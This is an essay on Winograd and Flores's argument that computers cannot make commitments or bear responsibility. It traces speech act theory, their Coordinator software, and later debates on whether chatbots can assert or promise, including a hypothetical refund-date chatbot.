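# Winograd and Flores's argument that computers cannot make commitments or bear responsibility

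## The book, speech acts and the meaning of commitment

*Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, is a book about the design of computer technology, though much of it is philosophy. Winograd and Flores argue that people take on commitments towards one another when they speak, that a computer can never do this, and that anyone who thinks it can is liable to lose sight of who is responsible. Their argument rests on speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed in the mid-twentieth century. A speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as asserting, requesting, promising or apologising. A commitment is an obligation that a speaker takes on towards others through a speech act, and they can hold the speaker to account for it.

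### The authors and the view they opposed

Winograd came to the subject from artificial intelligence research. As a graduate student at MIT in the late 1960s, he wrote SHRDLU, a program that took typed English sentences about a small world of coloured blocks and answered in English. A user could tell it to pick up a big red block, or ask whether the table could pick up blocks, to which it answered "NO". Marvin Minsky, who had built up AI research at MIT, cited SHRDLU as a sign of what was coming. Others objected that it used only a handful of words and concepts, which Winograd called "a perfectly legitimate critique" in a 2017 strategy+business profile, *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?*

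Flores had been Minister of Economics and then of Finance in Salvador Allende's government in Chile. After the 1973 coup he spent three years in prison, where he read philosophy that friends and family smuggled in. Amnesty International helped get him out, and he ended up in Stanford's computer science department, where Winograd was teaching. The two met in 1976 and began going to informal lunches at Berkeley that Searle led with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and fierce critic of AI. They took ten years to write the book.

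Winograd and Flores argued against what they called the "rationalistic tradition". *Care at the Edge of Automation* (Rousse, 2025) summarises this as the view that intelligence consists in formal operations on explicit representations, that to act is to solve a problem by choosing among definite alternatives, and that to communicate is to transmit information. In *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, Winograd (1987) gives the example of a hospital nurse who phones the pharmacy, finds out which drugs are available and orders one. An analyst in the rationalistic tradition studies the drug database and the rules for choosing a drug. Winograd looks at the ordering and the exchanges that follow until somebody has filled the order. He grants that both descriptions are accurate.

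The book goes further and flatly denies that anyone can build a machine that exhibits or successfully models intelligent behaviour. This claim about ability is best kept apart from the argument about commitment, which concerns whether a computer can have obligations to anyone.

John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, was unimpressed. McCarthy (1986) wrote that he would defend the rationalistic orientation against the attack if Winograd had "bothered to present some of the attack". But he admitted that some of the examples were difficult for existing formal methods, and he especially liked one about water in a refrigerator. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, hears "yes", cannot find it, and then learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. Meaningness' *purpose of meaning* points out that the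 same answer would be sensible if the person asking were worried about damp, or if two people dying of thirst in a desert came across an eggplant growing in an abandoned refrigerator. These cases differ in their background, the shared and largely unstated understanding against which people interpret what they hear. McCarthy expected that richer logics, perhaps with contexts written into them, could handle such cases, while Winograd and Flores thought the problem was treating language as a store of facts.

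### Saying as doing

Austin's *How to Do Things with Words*, published posthumously in 1962, starts from utterances like "I pronounce you husband and wife". When the right person says this in the right setting, the words create a marriage rather than describe one. Austin called such utterances performatives. They are not true or false in any simple sense, but they can go wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes two ways this happens. In a misfire, the act fails. A bystander who tells an ocean liner "I declare this ship the *Noam Chomsky*" has not named it, because he lacks the authority. In an abuse, the act takes effect but is defective. Someone who promises to come to lunch without intending to has still made a promise, though an insincere one.

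Austin began by setting performatives against ordinary statements and ended by giving up the contrast, since making a statement is also something a speaker does. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), calls the parallel exact. He then sorted speech acts ("illocutionary acts" in his and Austin's vocabulary) into five classes, chiefly by their point:

- An assertive commits the speaker to something's being the case: "She has had her medicine." (Searle's own word in 1975 was "representative".)
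- A directive tries to get the hearer to do something: "Please give her the medicine." Questions belong here, because they try to get an answer.
- A commissive commits the speaker to a future course of action: "I'll give it to her at noon."
- A declaration makes something so: "You're hired."
- An expressive expresses a psychological state about some situation: "I'm sorry it was late."

Declarations nearly always depend on an institution. A person needs the right position in a firm to hire someone, or in a court to pronounce a defendant guilty. In Searle's view, a speaker needs only to follow the rules of the language to make a promise or state that it is raining, so any standing a promisor must have is not an official post.

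### What it takes to promise, and to assert

A decade earlier, *What is a Speech Act?* (Searle, 1965) had tried to state exactly when a person makes a sincere promise. It gave nine conditions. Speaker and hearer must understand the language, know what they are doing and not be joking or play-acting, and the speaker must not be under duress (1). The sentence must express some content (2), and that content must be a future act by the speaker (3), so nobody can promise to have done something, or promise that someone else will do it. The hearer must want the thing done, and the speaker must believe so (4). A teacher who tells a lazy student "I promise you I will give you a failing grade" is therefore warning the student, not promising. It must also not be obvious that the speaker would do the thing anyway (5), which is why a happily married man who promises not to desert his wife next week will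 alarm her.

The sixth and seventh conditions are the most important. The speaker must intend to do the act (6, the sincerity condition) and must intend the utterance to place him under an obligation to do it (7, the essential condition). The remaining two connect these intentions to language. The speaker must intend the hearer to recognise them through the sentence's conventional meaning (8), and the rules of the language must reserve the sentence for this use (9).

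This list does not account for false promises, which still bind the people who make them. Searle therefore weakened condition 6. The speaker need not intend to do the act, but must take responsibility for intending it, which is why "I promise to do it but I do not intend to" sounds absurd. He left condition 7 unchanged, so the speaker must still intend the words to be binding. Mr Pickwick, in Dickens's novel, had no such intention, so he did not promise to marry his landlady.

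On this account, a promise involves both the speaker's intentions and a public rule under which the utterance "counts as" taking on an obligation. Searle thought that asking how a promise can create an obligation was like asking how a touchdown can create six points. Winograd leans towards the public side. He writes that speech acts take effect because speaker and hearer both know that the act has taken place, so an apology that nobody hears is not an apology.

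An assertion commits the speaker, though less obviously than a promise does. A person who says "she has had her medicine" has not undertaken to do anything, but the speaker can be asked "How do you know that?" and ought to take the statement back if there is no adequate answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this to separate assertions from weaker acts. Someone who conjectures owes some reason, but not a full justification, and someone who guesses owes none. A speaker can also withdraw an assertion, unlike a physical act, and then no longer has to defend it. The eggplant answer also fails by this standard, because "Yes" committed its speaker to there being water of the kind the questioner wanted.

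### One request from start to finish

Speech acts come in sequences, and Winograd and Flores were most interested in the conversation for action, their model of how people make, accept, fulfil or drop a request. A doctor makes such a request by telling a nurse, "Give the patient some diazine." In his 1987 paper, Winograd draws the model as a network of numbered states.

The request puts the conversation in State 2. The nurse can promise, decline, or make a counter-offer, and the doctor can still withdraw the request. If the nurse declines, the conversation is over. If she promises, it moves to State 3, and she has a commitment. Later she reports that she has given the drug (State 4). The doctor may declare himself satisfied, which closes the conversation successfully (State 5), or he may reject the report, which returns it to State 3 with the nurse still committed. Either of them can also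 back out along the way, which ends the conversation in State 7 or 9. If the nurse cancels her promise, it ends in State 7. Neither party is then waiting for the other to act, although nobody has satisfied the original request.

Every move in the network is a speech act, so the diagram does not show the nurse giving the drug, which happens between her promise and her report. Silence can count as a move, as when the doctor sees the entry in the chart and does not object. Requests can also be implicit. A manager does not ask each employee every morning to come to work, because "You're hired" made that request once and for all. The network also leaves out what happens to people who break their word, which Winograd calls important but outside what he is formalising.

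The doctor and the nurse also have to agree on what would count as fulfilling the request. Winograd insists that these conditions of satisfaction "exist in the listening" and are not objective facts. The nurse may reply "Right now, or with the morning meds?" or "What dosage?", but however many questions she asks, something stays unspecified. Whether a request for Tylenol allows the generic equivalent, for example, depends on local rules and habits. Their shared background usually fills the gap. When it does not, there is a breakdown, in which smooth activity fails and people have to notice and deal with something they had taken for granted. The nurse reports that the job is done, the doctor says it is not, and both may be sincere. The words alone cannot settle who is right, so they have to discuss what the request was.

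### What commitment is not

A speaker takes on a commitment openly, and wanting to take it on is not enough. An intention is private, and a person can drop one without wronging anybody. Searle remarks in the taxonomy that "intending is never a speech act," though expressing an intention usually is. It is also not enough that other people know what someone is trying to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a dying uncle who is trying to leave his nephew a fortune, as everyone in the room can tell. If he dies before getting the words out, the nephew inherits nothing.

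A prediction is public, but it does not oblige the forecaster to make it come true. Searle classes it as an assertion about the future, so the forecaster must answer for her grounds and will turn out right or wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective has written "bacon" and the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct his list. If the shopper's own list says "bacon", he cannot fix his mistake by crossing the word out when he gets home. A prediction is like the detective's list, and a promise is like the shopper's. The same sentence can serve as either, since "I'll be there by six" may be a forecast about the traffic or a promise to arrive by then.

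Game theorists use "commitment" in yet another sense. A player makes a credible commitment by changing the situation so that backing out becomes harmful to the player or impossible, as when a general burns the bridge behind his own army. The general has not promised the enemy anything. A friend who says she will help with a house move on Saturday is also committed, even though she could stay in bed and face only some reproach. Both kinds of commitment often occur together, as when a builder gives his word and also puts down a deposit. But a time lock on a safe can hold people to a plan even though the lock has made no promise and has no obligation to explain itself.

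### The Coordinator

Flores founded a company, Action Technologies, to turn the theory into software, and Winograd took a year's leave to help. Its program, The Coordinator, came out in 1986 for IBM personal computers. It looked like an electronic mail system, but to send a message a user chose "Request" or "Offer" from a menu, named the addressee, and typed whatever she liked under the prompt "What is your request?" The program then prompted her for up to three dates: one for a reply, one for completion and one for an alert.

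The recipient's menu followed the network, listing "Promise", "Counter-offer", "Decline" and "Report-completion", along with side moves such as "Commit-to-commit", which meant agreeing to say by a certain day whether he could promise. Once he had promised, "Decline" disappeared, and he could only report completion or cancel, with or without a new promise. Either party could list promises made, requests outstanding or commitments due on a given date.

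The program did not interpret the text of messages. Winograd describes this as a key design decision. People do the interpreting, and the program handles only what they have explicitly declared, such as that a message is a request. Two colleagues who often had lunch together could use "Noon?" as a request. A user who picked "Promise" got a ready-made message reading "I promise to do as you request", and a surprising number of people sent such messages unchanged. The user was still the one making the promise, even though the program had composed the sentence. The program also could not enforce the promise, since it had, in Winograd's words, "no magic to coerce people to come through with what they promise".

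In "Accomplishment" (*Communications of the ACM*, 2003), the computer scientist Peter Denning says The Coordinator reached half a million machines. His host at a 1987 demonstration claimed to manage twice as many projects with it as Denning could with ordinary email, and Denning says he soon saw the same gains. Denning is only one satisfied user, and Winograd, who also reports improved work, was involved in the company. The evidence shows that people could work this way, which gives some support to the model of conversation but not to any thesis about what computers are.

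Winograd openly acknowledged the blindness of his own approach, meaning what its fixed terms hide. It leaves out motives and explains little about how people in authority keep their power. In his example of a Norwegian ward, nurses could face lawsuits or punishment for mistakes, so they had a reason not to record them. People may be just as cautious about having their promises recorded.

The Coordinator is still the clearest example of what Winograd and Flores thought a computer could be. The course notes *Creativity And Commitment* reproduce a passage in which they accept that a machine can serve as "a medium in which the commitments of its designers are conveyed". In The Coordinator, the commitments were the users', and each one had a person's name on it. Winograd also imagined a less clear case, in which a pharmacist stops answering drug orders one by one and installs a machine that fills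 them automatically. Nobody promises anything when a particular order arrives. Winograd treats the arrangement as the pharmacist's standing declaration of how to respond, and then asks who will talk to the doctor when an order does not fit the form.

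## Why Winograd and Flores say a program cannot commit itself

Winograd and Flores hold that the pharmacist's order-filling machine has promised nothing, and that no better machine could. They explain why on page 106 of their book, in a passage that *Creativity And Commitment* reproduces. People treat one another as "responsible beings" as well as rational ones, and being human includes being able to make commitments and answer for the actions that follow from them. "A computer can never enter into a commitment," they write, and so it can never take part in human discourse.

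### The argument in four steps

Winograd and Flores assert more on this page than they argue. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning is:

1. To use language as people do is to enter into commitments.
2. Only a responsible being, one that others can hold to what it has undertaken, can enter into commitments.
3. A computer is not a responsible being.
4. So a computer cannot enter into commitments, and cannot take part in human discourse.

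Winograd and Flores's argument requires only that speakers be able to commit themselves, so the first premise can allow for speech that commits the speaker to nothing. An actor who says "I'll kill him" on stage makes no commitment, and people also swear, recite and tell jokes. The actor can still walk off the stage and promise to be back for the evening performance, whereas a computer, as they see it, has no comparable life outside its role in which to make a promise.

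They apply this even to plain statements of fact, and say that the ability to utter a "true statement" depends on the potential for commitment. That is hard to believe at first. SHRDLU was right that the table could not pick up blocks, and it could even describe the steps by which it had reached a result, as Alexander Riegler, in *Konstruierte Illusionen*, a German essay on the book, points out. So SHRDLU could give reasons, in a way. On Winograd and Flores's account it did not owe anyone a reason, and a user who got a wrong answer could complain only to Winograd. What the program printed conveyed the commitments of the man who wrote its rules, though he never saw most of its sentences. (Whether words can count as the speech of someone who never saw them is a question about proxy speech, in which one party produces an utterance that counts as another's.)

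The argument depends mainly on its third premise. Winograd and Flores support this premise with one point about what programs can do and another about how people deal with one another.

### Blindness

The blindness that Winograd admitted in his own approach affects anyone who analyses a situation. He and Flores regard it as inescapable, because nobody can reflect on anything without abstracting from it. People can find new terms when the old ones fail, but a program can work only with the objects, properties and relations that its programmer specified.

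Their example is DOCTOR, the script with which Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. If a user typed "I am swallowing poison," it would reply "How long have you been swallowing poison?" Weizenbaum had anticipated sentences of that form, but the script could not respond to what this one implied. Winograd and Flores deny that more reasoning power would have helped. They consider SHRDLU equally blind, even though it could reason about its blocks. DOCTOR works with even fewer objects and properties than SHRDLU, although it seems to deal with the whole of human life.

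Blindness bears on commitment because Winograd and Flores define understanding as a commitment to carry on a dialogue in which new distinctions can emerge. A nurse who promises to give a drug "now" also commits to working out with the doctor what "now" meant if they turn out to disagree. A program that has only its programmer's terms cannot do its part in that discussion.

Denning (1988), in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems*, reverses the connection. He takes from Flores the idea that commitment gives people a motive to deal with breakdowns by recasting the problem. Expert systems, which apply rules their designers drew from human specialists, stay within the context they were built for, and Denning thinks this makes them brittle. He imagines a diagnostic program written before anyone understood the immune system. Medical researchers could discover that it missed a whole class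 of diseases, but the program could not.

Winograd compared such programs to a bureaucracy. In his 1987 essay "Thinking Machines: Can There Be? Are We?", reprinted in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995), he describes both as rigid, obtuse and unable to adapt to changing circumstances. He blames "patchwork rationalism", his name for building a mind out of common-sense introspection, improvised programming and interviews with experts. Riegler, citing Winograd, says that typical expert systems of the time had several thousand rules but reached the right diagnosis in only 75 per cent of cases. Winograd still expected designers to find suitable uses for AI, since bureaucracies have strengths that go with their weaknesses.

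The comparison illustrates blindness well, but it weakens the argument that a blind program cannot commit itself. A clerk in a licensing office may have only the categories on the form, and may fail to see that an applicant fits none of them. If he says "You'll have it by Friday", he has still made a promise that the applicant can hold him to, even if he keeps it badly. So even if every program were as blind as DOCTOR, Winograd and Flores would need a further reason to say that no program can promise.

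### Programs that learn

DOCTOR and SHRDLU ran on rules that people had written by hand. Winograd and Flores also considered three kinds of program that learn, and dismissed each of them. The first adjusts numerical weights to improve its score, but only within a structure that somebody else has fixed. The second forms new concepts, but only by combining ones that the programmer supplied. The third evolves, which they allowed might produce new structure in principle, but they thought the space of possibilities was so vast that no meaningful learning would happen in practice.

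Riegler complains that the book takes about a hundred pages to reach the subject, and he thinks its point about evolution is out of date. Ingo Rechenberg had used evolutionary methods to optimise technical systems by 1973, and genetic algorithms became an established technique soon after the book appeared. Winograd and Flores could reply that improving a design within limits set by an engineer is only another kind of weight adjustment. Riegler's other example, the electromechanical machines Gordon Pask worked on in the 1950s, is harder to dismiss because they developed their own sensors and so came to respond to differences nobody had built them to detect.

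The point about weights matters most today because language models learn by adjusting their weights. Winograd and Flores assumed that a fixed structure also fixes the terms in which a program represents the world. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who agreed with them about expert systems, gave reasons to doubt this in a 1988 article that Informatica reprints just before Winograd's. They discuss a small neural network, a program made of layers of connected units, that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. After training, some units responded to features that no programmer had written down, such as a person's generation or nationality. From other random starting points, the network seemed to learn its associations without any obvious use of such features. The brothers concluded that an observer can always describe the units as detecting features of some kind, but that most of these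 features will have no name in any human vocabulary. Teaching the network one more association can also change what some units detect.

The Dreyfus brothers still thought the network depended on its designer's judgement. The designer chooses an architecture that rules out some generalisations and decides which of the rest count as correct. If the network makes a surprising association, it may have failed to generalise, or it may have generalised under a definition different from the designer's. They suggested that to generalise as people do, a network would have to share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a body that could be harmed.

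Denning was more hopeful, although he accepted the book's account of blindness. He described two ways of designing a robot to hit home runs. One designer writes rules for computing where the ball will be and swinging the bat to meet it. Another lets the robot swing at pitches and learn from the results. Denning favoured the second, and noted that speech recognition researchers were already making progress by showing their systems examples.

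Language models belong to this second line. *Can Machines Be in Language?*, a 2024 column by Denning and Rousse in Communications of the ACM, describes how developers make one. They train a network to predict the next word across billions of words of text, ask people to score samples of its answers, and adjust its weights so that its answers score higher. People set the target, but nobody lists the objects and properties in the world. A current chatbot that receives the message "I am swallowing poison" will normally urge the user to get emergency help, and no programmer had to write a pattern for poison. The part of Winograd and Flores's case against learning that concerns responding to what nobody anticipated does not hold for these models.

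Denning and Rousse have a newer version of the objection. They say that much of what people know is tacit, so it never gets into the texts a model trains on, and a model is unlikely to infer it. They underestimate what text contains. Hardly anyone writes down that a person who asks if there is water in the refrigerator probably wants to drink it, but people answer such questions with this in mind, and a model can learn it from their answers.

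Another part of the worry still holds. In *What's up with AI*, a talk to the Topos Institute, Winograd (2025) criticises efforts to align AI with "human values" for assuming that people can state once and for all what matters and then optimise for it. This applies the blindness argument to what designers reward rather than to the terms in which a program works. It gives good reason to expect models to go wrong in ways their makers did not foresee, but no reason to think that models cannot commit themselves, since people often distrust each other's promises without doubting that they are promises.

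### People as responsible beings

The social argument would apply even to a program with no blind spots. People remind one another of promises, complain when someone breaks them, and demand or accept excuses. Winograd and Flores think that a computer cannot take part in these dealings. Denning and Rousse appeal to current practice, in which people hold a language model's designers responsible for the damage it causes and do not blame the machine.

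That may describe current practice accurately, but it cannot support the word "never", because practices change. The argument could also be circular, if a computer cannot commit itself because it is not a responsible being, and is not a responsible being because nobody holds it to commitments. To avoid this, a defender of Winograd and Flores has to identify something about computers that would make holding them responsible a mistake rather than merely unusual.

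When the book came out in German, Michael Mohnhaupt and Klaus Rehkämper made the related complaint that its claims had so little empirical content that hardly anything could refute them. Riegler also finds it short of rigorous argument and examples, but he adds in its defence that Winograd and Flores wanted to expose something that had gone wrong, not to produce a rationalistic analysis. They called their critique "anti-illusionist". The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of the book in 1987. The reviewers included Lucy Suchman, Mark Stefik and Daniel Bobrow, and William Clancey, who had subtitled an earlier version of his review "a favorable interpretation". Otherwise, according to Riegler, the core of the field largely ignored the book.

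The complaint about evidence is only partly fair to the argument about commitment. We could not learn by testing a program that it owes somebody something, just as we could not learn by chemically testing a banknote that it is legal tender, and the same is generally true of claims about standing. Still, people who say that computers can never have a certain standing should be able to say which facts about computers rule it out.

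Denning and Rousse give three reasons why language models cannot "yet" take part in making requests and promises. They say a model lacks the common sense to understand people's concerns, lacks an embodied presence with which to carry out future actions, and cannot be emotionally affected by the breakdown of a relationship. Despite the "yet", they also say flatly that machines cannot care. Because they say "yet", it is worth comparing the models they describe with the agents of 2026, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running programs, editing files and sending messages.

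Concern here means both recognising what matters to other people and having things matter to oneself. Agents have improved at recognising what matters to others. They can often tell what a vague request is for, and can ask when it is unclear. It is harder to judge whether anything matters to the agents themselves. An agent may spend hours working round obstacles to finish a job, then drop it when the user says to stop and show no sign of loss. But a person can make a promise without caring much about its content. A plumber who is bored by a customer's bathroom still owes her the work, and on Searle's account even an insincere promise is binding. If promising does require concern, it must be concern for something more general, such as being someone who keeps promises.

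The lack of a body is the weakest of the three reasons. Many promises don't require one, such as a promise to send a report by noon or to book a room, and agents do these things. But a body also makes a promisor one particular person, whom the other party can find next week. An agent's run may end tonight, ten copies of it may be working at once, and the company that operates it may switch to another model before the report is due. Saved notes can let a new run continue the job, much as a nurse coming on shift reads the chart. But the nurse takes over responsibility by accepting the shift, and it is unclear what an agent would have to do to take over responsibility in this way. Denning and Rousse allow that a language model could keep records of agreements and pass them on to the responsible parties, which is close to what The Coordinator did.

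The strongest argument is that a program is not vulnerable to the consequences of breaking its word. When a person keeps breaking her word, others become angry, distrust her and stop dealing with her. If a software agent misses a noon deadline and prints an apology, the customer may leave, but the company bears the loss. An engineer could give the agent a deposit to forfeit, or a reputation score that falls with every failure. This might make its behaviour more dependable without placing it under an obligation.

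Denning and Rousse describe the vulnerability as emotional, but that requirement is too strict even for people. A man who feels nothing when his friends are angry with him still owes them the money he borrowed. He has money, liberty and a good name, and they can make demands on these whatever he feels. It would be better to define the vulnerability as having something to lose, and present agents lack that too, as far as anyone can tell.

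### From commitment to care

Rousse suggests that all this stems from people being fragile, mortal and dependent on one another, which is probably why they care about things. Winograd now also sees care as the difference between humans and computers. One slide of his October 2025 talk lists ten candidates for that difference, including consciousness, intelligence, understanding and autonomy, and the next slide adds "Care" to the list. Later in the talk, he quotes Rousse and a co-author, Spivak, who say that care is something people do and are, whereas values are things they have and can list.

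Care differs from commitment. A man may lie awake worrying about a sick neighbour without having promised her anything, and a nurse can promise medicine to a patient she dislikes. In the 1986 argument, commitment is public, so people can establish that someone made a promise without knowing how he felt about it. Whether he cares, however, depends on what he is like. Anyone who rests the argument on care must therefore show that machines do not care, which raises questions about minds that the social argument could avoid.

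Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, count the book among the forerunners of their view that computation alone cannot produce consciousness. But the four steps of Winograd and Flores's argument do not mention consciousness, and someone who thinks that machines may one day be conscious could accept all four. A being can also be conscious without being able to promise anything, as a newborn baby is.

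Winograd's practical conclusions are not absolute. In an endorsement of Brian Cantwell Smith's *Computational Reflections*, he writes that generative AI is of limited suitability for roles that require understanding, care and responsibility. He told The Almanac, a local newspaper, that people should not use AI "where human care is really what matters". This advice does not depend on the argument about commitment, because a dying patient may want a person to sit with her even if a machine could make and keep a promise to come every day.

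## Can a machine assert or promise? Rival accounts

Winograd and Flores argue that computers cannot make commitments or bear responsibility. Suppose a customer returns a pair of boots to an online shop, and the shop's chatbot, which runs on a language model, tells her, "Your refund will arrive by Friday." The refund doesn't arrive. If they are right, the chatbot cannot have promised her anything, so either the shop made a promise through it or nobody did.

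The wording could be a forecast or a promise. Searle's rule is that people can promise only their own acts. If the shop's accounts department pays refunds and the chatbot only gives out dates, then by this rule the chatbot could at most have predicted the refund, though the shop could have promised it. A chatbot that can issue refunds itself is a harder case.

### Programs that make promises

McCarthy, who reviewed the book coolly in 1986, had begun thinking about promises by programs at least two years earlier. In *Abstract actions* (1985), which he took from a note of February 1984, he uses promises as his example of a performative and suggests that programs could usefully perform "abstract performatives", such as reserving a seat.

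In *Elephant 2000*, McCarthy (1990) proposed a programming language for programs that deal with people or with other organisations' programs. Every message in or out is a speech act of a declared type, such as a question, an answer, an offer, an acceptance or a promise. Each type has its own standards. Answers should be truthful and responsive, and promises should be kept, so a program that breaks a promise is to that extent incorrect. The language also lets a program refer directly to the past. An airline's program can treat a passenger as having a reservation if he has made one and has not cancelled it.

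An Elephant program that sent the refund message as a promise would be incorrect if no refund came. McCarthy also separates what a program must output from what it must accomplish in the world. If the program orders the payment on Wednesday and the bank loses it, the output is correct but the customer doesn't get the refund.

This needs only a thin notion of promising, in which a promise is a message of the right type, with a condition that would fulfil it and a way to check whether that condition was met. The Coordinator kept similar records, but a person chose "Promise" from the menu.

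Winograd and Flores would say that a broken promise has here become a program error, and that an error does not by itself wrong anybody. The shop's programmers could make the program correct again by relabelling its messages as forecasts, but that would not help the customer. She needs someone who owes her the refund and can discuss with her whether "arrive" meant that her bank had received the money or that she could spend it. McCarthy's view meets part of this need. He holds that programs in commerce take on obligations on behalf of their owners, so he too would send the customer to the shop. He disagrees with Winograd and Flores about whether the program has promised, but much less about who has to pay the refund.

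### Speaking for the shop

Philosophers have since explained in more detail how a machine could speak as a proxy for another party, whom they call the principal. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, argues that language-generating systems can author original messages and even simulate the force of a speech act, but he does not hold them responsible for what they produce. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, retell his example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter out for a bag of flour. The request she delivers is her father's. Nickel thinks responsibility for a machine's speech likewise lies with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all".

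Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, specify when a proxy speaks for its principal. A spokesperson can announce that the city council approves money for a new bus station even though she voted against it. A tax collector who writes to demand an unpaid balance expresses a demand the state was already committed to making. If the state taxes income at 6 per cent and someone earns $50,000, it is committed to demanding $3,000 before anyone writes a letter. The collector needs authority to speak for the state and has to stay within its commitments. He does not need the intention that the philosopher Paul Grice thought was required for meaning something, which is to produce an effect in the hearer partly through the hearer's recognition of that intention.

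Green and Michel then put machines in the collector's place. Traffic I, an imaginary system, photographs speeding cars and posts their drivers a demand for 50 euros. Green and Michel doubt that it asserts anything, because it has goals only in the way an automated supermarket till does. RobotCop, also imaginary, patrols the hard shoulder, asks drivers why they were speeding, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel would credit it with beliefs and objectives if the best explanation of its behaviour required them. A machine that believes a marble is in the bowl, for example, should be able to tell marbles from dice and infer that the marble is not in the cup. They conclude that RobotCop would perform speech acts for the police department, but they claim only that such machines are possible. In a later article, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of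 Meaning*, Green stays agnostic about whether language models perform speech acts. He argues that they at least produce real words with their usual meanings, so "your refund" in the chatbot's message refers to the customer's refund, regardless of whom the message commits.

This account works well for the refund if the chatbot got the date right. Suppose the shop promises in its terms to give a refund within five working days of a return, and the warehouse logged the boots the previous Friday. The shop was already committed to paying by this Friday when the chatbot told the customer it would. If the money does not come, the shop has broken its promise.

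But suppose the terms allow fourteen days and the chatbot made Friday up. Its message then falls outside the shop's commitments, so Green and Michel's condition is not met. They offer that condition as sufficient, not necessary, so the shop might still be bound in some other way, most obviously because it put the chatbot on its website to answer questions like this one and gave the customer no reason to doubt the answer. If a clerk had told her Friday, she would have had a fair complaint against the shop, whatever its written terms. Courts have had to decide whether the same goes for chatbots. A proxy view that covers this case has to consider what the principal led people to expect, as well as what it had already undertaken.

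Green and Michel are also wary of extending their view to every speech act. A sincere apology seems to require regret, which is a feeling. If the chatbot writes on Monday that it is sorry about the delay, perhaps nobody at the shop knows about it yet.

### When there is no clear principal

The refund is an easy case for the proxy view in one respect, because the chatbot plainly works for the shop. Williams and Bayne object that most conversations with chatbots are not like this. A person or an organisation chose the words of a recorded "Please mind the gap". But when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot whether suede boots survive snow, an algorithm produces the answer without direct human involvement, and the developer has neither endorsed nor seen it.

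Their second objection, which they take from the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, applies even when there is a principal. A proxy who reads out a script only relays it, and advanced chatbots seem to do more than that. A proxy who is free to interpret what the principal thinks does make assertions about the principal's views. But then the proxy needs whatever abilities an ordinary speaker needs, and the proxy view was supposed to make these unnecessary.

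This second objection has less force against promises than against assertions. A lawyer who negotiates a settlement uses her own judgement and says many things on her own account, but her client has to pay. The chatbot could likewise assert things in its own right while the shop alone owed the refund.

Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", somewhere between things that cannot assert and speakers who fully can. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" The toddler has some of the abilities that go into asserting, but only partly. Williams and Bayne think the same is true of chatbots, though with a different mix of strengths. Chatbots can explain and defend what they have told someone, avoid contradicting it, and take it back when it turns out to be unsupported.

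Butlin and Viebahn think that a speaker can assert only if others can sanction it for getting things wrong. Others must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for it. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It meets the first two conditions, but nobody would say that it had been punished. They argue that chatbots also fail the third condition. Winograd and Flores's defenders make much the same point when they say that a program has nothing to lose. Williams and Bayne reply that meeting two of the three conditions suggests partial assertion, and that the thermometer lacks most of a chatbot's other abilities.

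Green and Michel had already rejected talk of degrees, because they regard promising, asserting and betting as all-or-nothing. This seems right about the outcome of a promise, since either someone owes the customer a refund or no one does. But the abilities behind promising can develop by degrees. A child comes to understand promises gradually, even though her parents either hold her to a particular promise or let it go. Williams and Bayne have good evidence that chatbots have some of these abilities, but Winograd and Flores's second premise is about standing rather than ability.

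Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, argue that ChatGPT cannot promise or assert, has no beliefs or intentions, and cannot take responsibility for its texts. The philosopher Fintan Mallory thinks that people who talk to chatbots are playing a kind of make-believe, like children using a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this view puts chatbots on a level with pocket calculators. The view also fits the refund case badly, because the customer is not pretending to want her money.

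Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, starts from the customer's side. Assertions and promises always create commitments towards a particular person, so when a chatbot produces one, somebody should be answerable to that person. Löhr thinks that no proxy can take on this responsibility, because people have to attribute the speech act to the chatbot itself to make sense of the conversation. We can either broaden our notion of responsibility to include chatbots, as Löhr prefers, or say that their output is not real speech and lose our means of describing what they do.

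People probably have more choice than that. The customer who types "You told me Friday!" into the chat window may mean the shop, as people do when they say "you" to a junior clerk. Even if she does blame the chatbot, her reaction does not make it able to owe her anything.

### Keeping score

So far the case against machine promises has relied heavily on the inner states that machines lack. Some philosophers doubt that these states should matter so much. Williams and Bayne discuss Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's suggestion, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), that current theories of assertion are "parochial" because they build in accidental features of human communication. Cappelen and Dever predict that some notion of asserting will fit machines once those features are removed. Williams and Bayne reply that the two have neither worked out such a theory nor shown that it would be better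 than the existing ones.

Robert Brandom's account of language seems to allow chatbots to make commitments, though he did not design it for machines. He describes conversation as scorekeeping, in which people keep track of what each speaker has committed herself to and what she is entitled to say. If a shop assistant says that the boots are leather, her listeners can also hold her to the claim that they are not plastic, and they stop treating her as entitled to say they are leather if she cannot back it up. A commitment on this account is a social status rather than a state of mind, so a customer can keep score on a chatbot without knowing what goes on inside it. The chatbot will also often give reasons when she asks for them.

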